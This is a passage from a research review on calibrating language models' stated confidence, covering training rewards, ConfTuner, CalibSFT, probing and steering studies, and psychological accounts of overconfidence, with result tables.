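They then had the model answer every question and state its confidence, and left the decision to a program. At each threshold, the program shows the answer if the stated confidence is high enough and withholds it otherwise. Wu and colleagues set the reward at 1 for showing a right answer, −1 for showing a wrong one and 2t − 1 for withholding at threshold t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this comes to

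2qc − q²

which is Damani's reward written another way. The squared penalty therefore has a practical meaning, as the average cost of misplaced confidence to users who accept different amounts of risk.

They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, on mathematics problems. The table reports a version of ECE that smooths the results instead of sorting them into bins. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

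| Test | Share correct after training | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76% | 0.33 → 0.03 | 0.79 → 0.96 |
| AIME 2025 | 62% | 0.45 → 0.08 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| BeyondAIME | 40% | 0.63 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.90 |
| SimpleQA | 6% | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |

On mathematics, this is the strongest error detection in any of the training experiments. It remained strong on the harder problems even as calibration worsened. Some of it came from training for correctness alone, which raised AUROC on BeyondAIME from 0.72 to 0.79.

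Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill that doesn't depend on factual knowledge. The higher AUROC on SimpleQA partly supports this, but the model got 94% of the answers wrong with a calibration error of 0.46, so it was still far too confident. They note that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA. This is a weak comparison, because Gemini got 45% of the questions wrong and would have had the same error if it had claimed to be certain of every answer.

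The training algorithm also uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. The critic's predictions were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on BeyondAIME (an error of 0.06 against 0.18) but worse on SimpleQA (0.67 against 0.46). Good calibration on the training subject therefore does not reliably predict good calibration on other subjects.

### Scoring every possible confidence figure

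Reinforcement learning scores only the confidence figures that a model writes, while *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores every figure the model could have written. This method, which beat ADVICE at error detection with Mistral and Gemma, has the model answer a question, then reads off the probability the model assigns to each confidence figure from 0 to 100. The training loss is the average squared penalty over all the figures, weighted by those probabilities.

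Suppose a model has an 80% chance of writing "90" as its confidence and a 20% chance of writing "10". The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65 if its answer is wrong and 0.17 if it is right. Training adjusts the probabilities to reduce this loss. The method needs only one answer per question, and 2,000 HotpotQA questions were enough. Training took four minutes on four GPUs.

The table compares the models before and after training. The unfamiliar sets are GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (questions that need several unstated steps) and TruthfulQA.

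| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Four unfamiliar sets: ECE | Four unfamiliar sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

For Llama and Qwen, AUROC rose more on the unfamiliar sets than on HotpotQA, which suggests they had learned more than how difficult HotpotQA was. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is a further test because both models were much less miscalibrated on it before training. Llama's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.13 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.70. Qwen's ECE did not change, but its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Unlike Damani's model on CommonsenseQA, neither became worse calibrated on the easier set as it grew more cautious.

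Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o. Across the five sets, its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own confidence. About three quarters of that gain came from StrategyQA, so the result is weak evidence that a small model can learn to spot a larger model's errors.

### The confidence figures a model already uses

A model can learn from a low confidence figure only if it sometimes writes one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and even for wrong answers, the confidence figures clustered at a few high values.

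The expected update to each confidence figure is provably proportional to how often the model already uses it. If a model writes "20%" once in a hundred attempts, eight attempts at a question have only about an 8% chance of including it, so training mostly shifts the model among the high figures it already prefers. ConfTuner doesn't depend on which figures are sampled, but its updates are still proportional to how often the model uses each figure, because its loss weights each one by its probability.

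The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with Damani's reward and two others, and tracked ECE and AUROC on the training questions. ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14. AUROC also fell, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68, so the model was learning to hedge on these questions.

Results on separate test questions were better. With Damani's reward, AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 on mathematics, and from 0.66 to 0.69 on general questions. The test results may be better because the researchers discarded any training question on which all eight attempts were right or all were wrong, which left fewer differences in difficulty for confidence to track. If so, much of what the model learned was to recognise hard questions rather than to tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

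The model's confidence did not fall enough on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training beforehand. Wang and colleagues had the model answer each question 50 times and gave every answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. They then sampled equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The model learned its reasoning only from correct answers but its confidence from all of them, which avoids the filter that ruined the Gemma 3 4B experiment.

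| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | General questions: ECE | General questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Damani's reward only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then Damani's reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT alone taught models to detect errors in mathematics but to hedge on everything else. On general questions, it nearly halved expected calibration error (ECE) but made confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two stages together did best on every measure without lowering accuracy. CalibSFT also improved results with four other confidence rewards.

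The combination also made confidence follow difficulty more closely. The correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 with Damani's reward alone to 0.96 with both stages across eight mathematics sets, and from 0.51 to 0.73 across eight general sets. Part of the trouble with easier and harder tests therefore seems to come from the narrow range of confidence figures that training starts with.

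### Confidence in the reasoning

In *RL-ARC* (2026), Lee and Lee had models state two confidence scores, one for the answer and one for the reasoning behind it. Their reward adds two penalties to Damani's. If the answer is right, the model loses points when the two scores differ. If the answer is wrong, the model loses points for the confidence it stated in its reasoning.

After mathematics training, the extra penalties raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.76 under Damani's reward to 0.83 on familiar problems, and from 0.66 to 0.69 on unfamiliar questions. On familiar problems, AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.80 to 0.81 for a Llama model, and on unfamiliar questions it did not change for either. ECE on unfamiliar questions still fell for all three models, which suggests that the penalties mainly lowered confidence in Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama model.

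The reward may explain this, because it is no longer a proper scoring rule with both penalties. If each penalty has a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating about 48% confidence. Smaller weights would still lower stated confidence, but by less. Lowering confidence would reduce models' usual overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, but make them underconfident where they were already well calibrated.

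Lee and Lee also tested Damani's reward and found that mathematics training with it barely changed how well Qwen3-8B detected its errors on unfamiliar questions (AUROC 0.65 before, 0.66 after). In Damani's experiment, the same model reached 0.71 on a different group of unfamiliar datasets after training on HotpotQA questions with missing information. The choice of training questions may therefore affect transfer as much as the choice of reward.

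### Small models and deployed ones

All the models trained in these experiments have about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wu and colleagues compared theirs with much larger commercial models from 2025, which they could only prompt. On BeyondAIME, the trained 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which was very different from its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.84 for GPT-5.

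On BeyondAIME, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini rose clearly with their stated confidence, while that of the other commercial models hardly varied with it. Training on scored confidence could produce this pattern, but so could other differences in how OpenAI builds its models.

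## Why stated confidence can change without better knowledge of errors

Training on scored confidence helped some small models identify more of their errors, while many of the prompts mainly changed the confidence that models stated. This difference may depend on what causes overconfidence. Psychologists have two main explanations, and each favours different remedies.

### One-sided evidence or a bad translation

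The first explanation is that people gather or weigh evidence in a one-sided way. Someone who leans towards an answer looks for facts that support it, finds some and feels sure. Walters and colleagues give the Iraq war as an example. The Bush administration promoted the hypothesis that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and observers may have sought out evidence for it and given that evidence too much weight.

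If this is right, the feeling of confidence is mistaken, and a formula applied afterwards can't be used to identify which answers rest on one-sided evidence. Considering contrary evidence should help, as Koriat and colleagues expected when they asked for reasons against an answer. It should also lower confidence mainly in wrong answers, because there are usually more reasons against them.

The other explanation is that people have sound doubts but express them badly as numbers. The remedy then depends on whether the numbers still rank the answers correctly. Suppose three answers have a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of being right, and the person's doubts match those chances. If they report 99%, 90% and 80%, the figures are too high but in the right order, so recalibration can fix them. If they report 90% every time, recalibration can only change it to 60% every time. Recovering the differences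 between the answers requires a better way to elicit them, such as training or a different question. This could raise AUROC even though the person has learned nothing new about the subject.

### People who know they don't know

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, studied how people handle their own uncertainty. They asked, for example, how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. The answer is uncertain because commutes vary and because most people don't know exactly how they vary. Someone who knew the census figures would face only the first kind of uncertainty, but everyone else should spread their probability more widely than the real distribution, because their picture of it may be wrong.

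Soll and colleagues' 2023 manuscript describes three experiments, and the published paper has four. In the manuscript's first experiment, 594 people online divided probability among ranges of commute times, incomes, home prices, education levels and temperatures in American cities. The researchers measured how concentrated these distributions were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every range gets the same probability and 1 when a single range gets all of it. People's distributions averaged 0.435 and the actual distributions averaged 0.404, but good calibration would have required 0.238. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 10 points on average.

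About half of these people also learned the median, which removed part of their ignorance. Their distributions were no more concentrated, but they were better placed, so overconfidence was about 8 points instead of 11. In the second experiment, with 672 people, some learned the most common range for only the first three questions. Losing this help did not make them spread their probability more widely than people in the other groups.

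The third experiment, with 960 people, came closest to identifying the mistake. Half estimated what share of a city's population fell into the most common of five categories, whichever that was. The others picked the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random resident belonged to it. The second group's estimates should have been lower than the first's, because they might have picked the wrong category.

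| | Average estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most common category, whichever it is | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of belonging to the category people picked | 41.0% | 28.0% |

On average, people judged the variation in the world almost perfectly. Nearly all of the 13-point overconfidence in the second row came from their failure to allow for the possibility that they had picked wrong.

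Some people also rated how sure they were of identifying the most common category. Those who were unsure gave their pick a lower probability, as they should. But those who were "extremely confident" gave their pick a probability 15 points higher than the share that equally confident people estimated for the most common category. These answers are inconsistent, because even a pick that is certain to be the most common category has a probability equal to that share.

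Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should combine them. Suppose someone thinks the most common category contains 40% of commuters, is 70% sure she has picked it, and expects her category to contain 20% if she is wrong. The probability that a commuter falls in her category should be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%, but averaging 70% and 40% gives 55%.

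This partly supports the translation explanation. The experiments show that people have doubts and use them badly, but not that the doubts are accurate. Only people who were "not at all confident" of their pick were well calibrated, and Soll and colleagues think that people also overestimate how much they know. Rating their doubts did not lower people's estimates on average, whereas listing specific missing facts lowered confidence by about 5 points in Walters's experiments. A form that asked for both figures and did the arithmetic might work better than either method.

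### Looking for doubt inside a model

Researchers can read an open model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text, whereas they can't read a person's doubts directly. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these activations, fitted to predict something such as whether the model will answer correctly. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about what it predicts. The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. Activation steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, to test whether this changes the output. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

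Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models tried each question 50 times to give its success rate. In Qwen, a probe on the activations before the answer began explained 55% of the variation in success rates on new questions. Another probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

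A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The follow-up analyses are more convincing. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted success, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The two signals are still somewhat related, since their best-matched combinations correlated at up to 0.40.

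Miao and Ungar's claim that miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit" is slightly too strong. They fitted the probe to answers marked right or wrong, so it may have learned that certain topics or kinds of problem are hard, which a teacher could also tell from the question. The probe's success doesn't show that the model itself could use this information. Better evidence would be a probe fitted to mathematics that also predicted success on trivia, but they report such a transfer test only for the confidence direction.

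### Turning confidence up and down

Steering shows most clearly that stated confidence can change without better knowledge of errors. Llama's stated confidence averaged 48% on TriviaQA questions. Steering the model in one direction lowered the average to 18%, and steering in the other direction raised it to 88%.

Miao and Ungar derived the steering direction from prompts that asked the model for its confidence and included different notes, such as one telling it to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". They subtracted the activations behind low stated confidence from those behind high stated confidence. With these prompts, the confidence direction was only weakly aligned with accuracy (a cosine of at most 0.26). This may be why telling a model to be cautious would make it hedge on every answer, because the instruction moves it along a direction that has little to do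 with whether its answers are correct.

When the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the two directions became opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to interference from solving the problem. But their prompt asked for the confidence figure first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem therefore seems to have been enough to make the directions opposed. The result still gives some support to asking for confidence in a separate conversation, as Answer-Free Confidence Estimation does.

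Their proposed correction uses the probe to estimate the chance of success on each question, then steers the model's stated confidence towards that estimate. On mathematics problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. They do not report AUROC. Stated confidence probably separates easy questions from hard ones better after steering, but all of the added information comes from the probe, so a developer could show users the probe's estimate and skip the steering. Because the probe reads the activations before the model answers, its estimate for a question is the same whether the answer turns out right or wrong.

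Work on somewhat larger models gives a more favourable view of stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, Magistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 7B automatically evaluate an answer as they produce it, store the result just after the answer and retrieve it when asked for a confidence figure. The stored evaluation explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. It could still be a poor guide to errors, because a signal that predicts a model's stated confidence does not necessarily predict whether the answer is right.

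### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* searched Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for the components that raise stated confidence. The study took questions the model had answered incorrectly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and kept the cases in which confidence then fell sharply. It traced this fall mainly to components in the middle and late layers, and these were largely the same across three sets of questions.

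In a control experiment with Qwen, confidence fell about as much when the researchers inserted a different wrong answer or an unrelated phrase as when they inserted the correct answer. The components seem to raise confidence in the model's original answer, whether or not it is correct. This is not quite ownership bias, because all these answers appeared in the model's own turn.

The components that inflate confidence also mostly differ from those that retrieve facts. In Qwen, the ten most important components for each task have only three in common. This agrees with Miao and Ungar's finding, which came from a quite different method.

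To reduce overconfidence, the researchers subtracted the same confidence-raising pattern from the activity of the top ten components on every question, or replaced that activity with a fixed average. The table compares the better of these interventions with Platt scaling, fitted to half the answers and tested on the other half. NQOpen, like PopQA, is a set of factual questions.

| ECE | Untreated | Best intervention | Platt scaling |
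|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better every time, even though these are the interventions' best results on the test questions themselves.

The paper has no AUROC figures, but its Brier scores suggest that the interventions did little to help users find errors. On NQOpen, Qwen's score improved from 0.485 to 0.159. The model got about 21% of these questions right, so giving every answer 21% confidence would have scored 0.165. On MMLU, it got 62.5% right, and the best intervention scored 0.263, worse than the 0.234 it would have scored with 62.5% confidence in every answer. Almost all of the benefit could therefore have come from lower average confidence.

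Ren, Li and colleagues (*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, 2026) tried a similar intervention on the probability a model assigns to its chosen option, rather than on its stated confidence. They used at most 40 marked questions per dataset to identify attention heads (the units that move information between words) that contributed to confident errors or did not contribute to confident correct answers, then switched off the eight or ten most influential. Calibration was slightly better than with temperature scaling. On MMLU, for example, ECE was 0.049 against 0.057 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 against 0.066 for Gemma-2-9B.

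Ren and colleagues designed the method for confident errors, but it helped unconfident correct answers more. Shifting all confidence towards the middle would also raise low confidence and lower high confidence. They tuned the method to leave confident correct answers almost unchanged, so it may detect some errors, but they did not measure AUROC either.

### Settling on an answer before reasoning

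Some evidence also suggests that models reason one-sidedly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's written reasoning at eleven points, from before the first word to the end, and had the model answer immediately each time. If the earliest answers match the final one, the model had settled on it before reasoning. The researchers call this premature confidence, though the test measures agreement between answers, not stated confidence.

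The experiments used Qwen2.5-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and o3-mini counted the logical flaws in their reasoning. On everyday-knowledge questions, reasoning that followed an early commitment to an answer had 0.47 flaws per answer, compared with 0.17 for reasoning that built up to its answer. On legal problems, the figures were 5.84 and 4.36. On expert science questions and multi-step puzzles, the gap was only about 10%.

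The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the model's own reasoning, but the count may be too high. In the paper's main example, the question is which ideas James might *not* like. The model writes that James would probably favour option D, then answers A. Gai and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but if James likes D, that is a good reason not to choose it.

People also defend answers they have already chosen, and Heath and Gonzalez's participants became more confident in a prediction by building a case for it. It isn't clear that models' confidence rises in the same way. Gai and colleagues did not ask for stated confidence along the way, and the confidence of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested fell as they worked. Early commitment is harmless when the model can already answer correctly.

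Gai and colleagues discouraged early commitment by changing the reward in reinforcement learning so that models lost points for reaching the right answer too early in their reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B then solved 61% of hard arithmetic puzzles, compared with 19% after ordinary training. Some of that gain came from rewarding partial progress in failed attempts, but penalising early commitment on correct attempts alone still added 24 points. Qwen3-8B answered 78% of science questions correctly, compared with 72% after ordinary training. The training also reduced flaws in the reasoning, but the researchers did not test whether it improved calibration.

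Premature confidence could make considering the opposite less effective. A prompt can ask for objections before the answer, but they may still come too late if the model has settled on its answer before writing anything.

### Which explanation fits models better

The translation explanation fits the small models better, especially the version in which a model's stated confidence leaves out some of its doubt. It would explain how ConfTuner could raise AUROC, even on unfamiliar subjects, with only a few minutes of training. That is too little to teach a model much about the world, but it could be enough to connect information the model already has to the confidence it states. If one-sided evidence were the main problem, asking for objections should also have improved discrimination, but it produced no clear gain among the coding agents.

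A model may have learned a false fact and repeat it with every internal sign of certainty. Stating the model's internal confidence more accurately can't fix that, but checking the fact against a document or a second model might.

These studies cannot settle the question for the largest models. Their models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and many date from 2024 or earlier. Miao and Ungar say that their findings may not hold at larger scales. Gai and colleagues found that premature confidence increased with model size among Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but only on chemistry questions. That range is too narrow to predict what happens in much larger models. Companies may also train their best models to report confidence in ways that these small models never learned. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, so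 only their developers could repeat the probe experiments on them.

Outsiders can still compare a closed model's stated confidence with another signal from the same model. On SimpleQA, agreement among Gemini 2.5 Flash's repeated answers predicted its errors much better than its stated confidence did. The answers therefore contained information about errors that the stated confidence left out, as the translation explanation predicts. In three open reasoning models, however, Del and colleagues found that stated confidence was on average the better signal for the same number of attempts. When a model reasons at length before stating its confidence, the stated figure may reflect more of its doubt.
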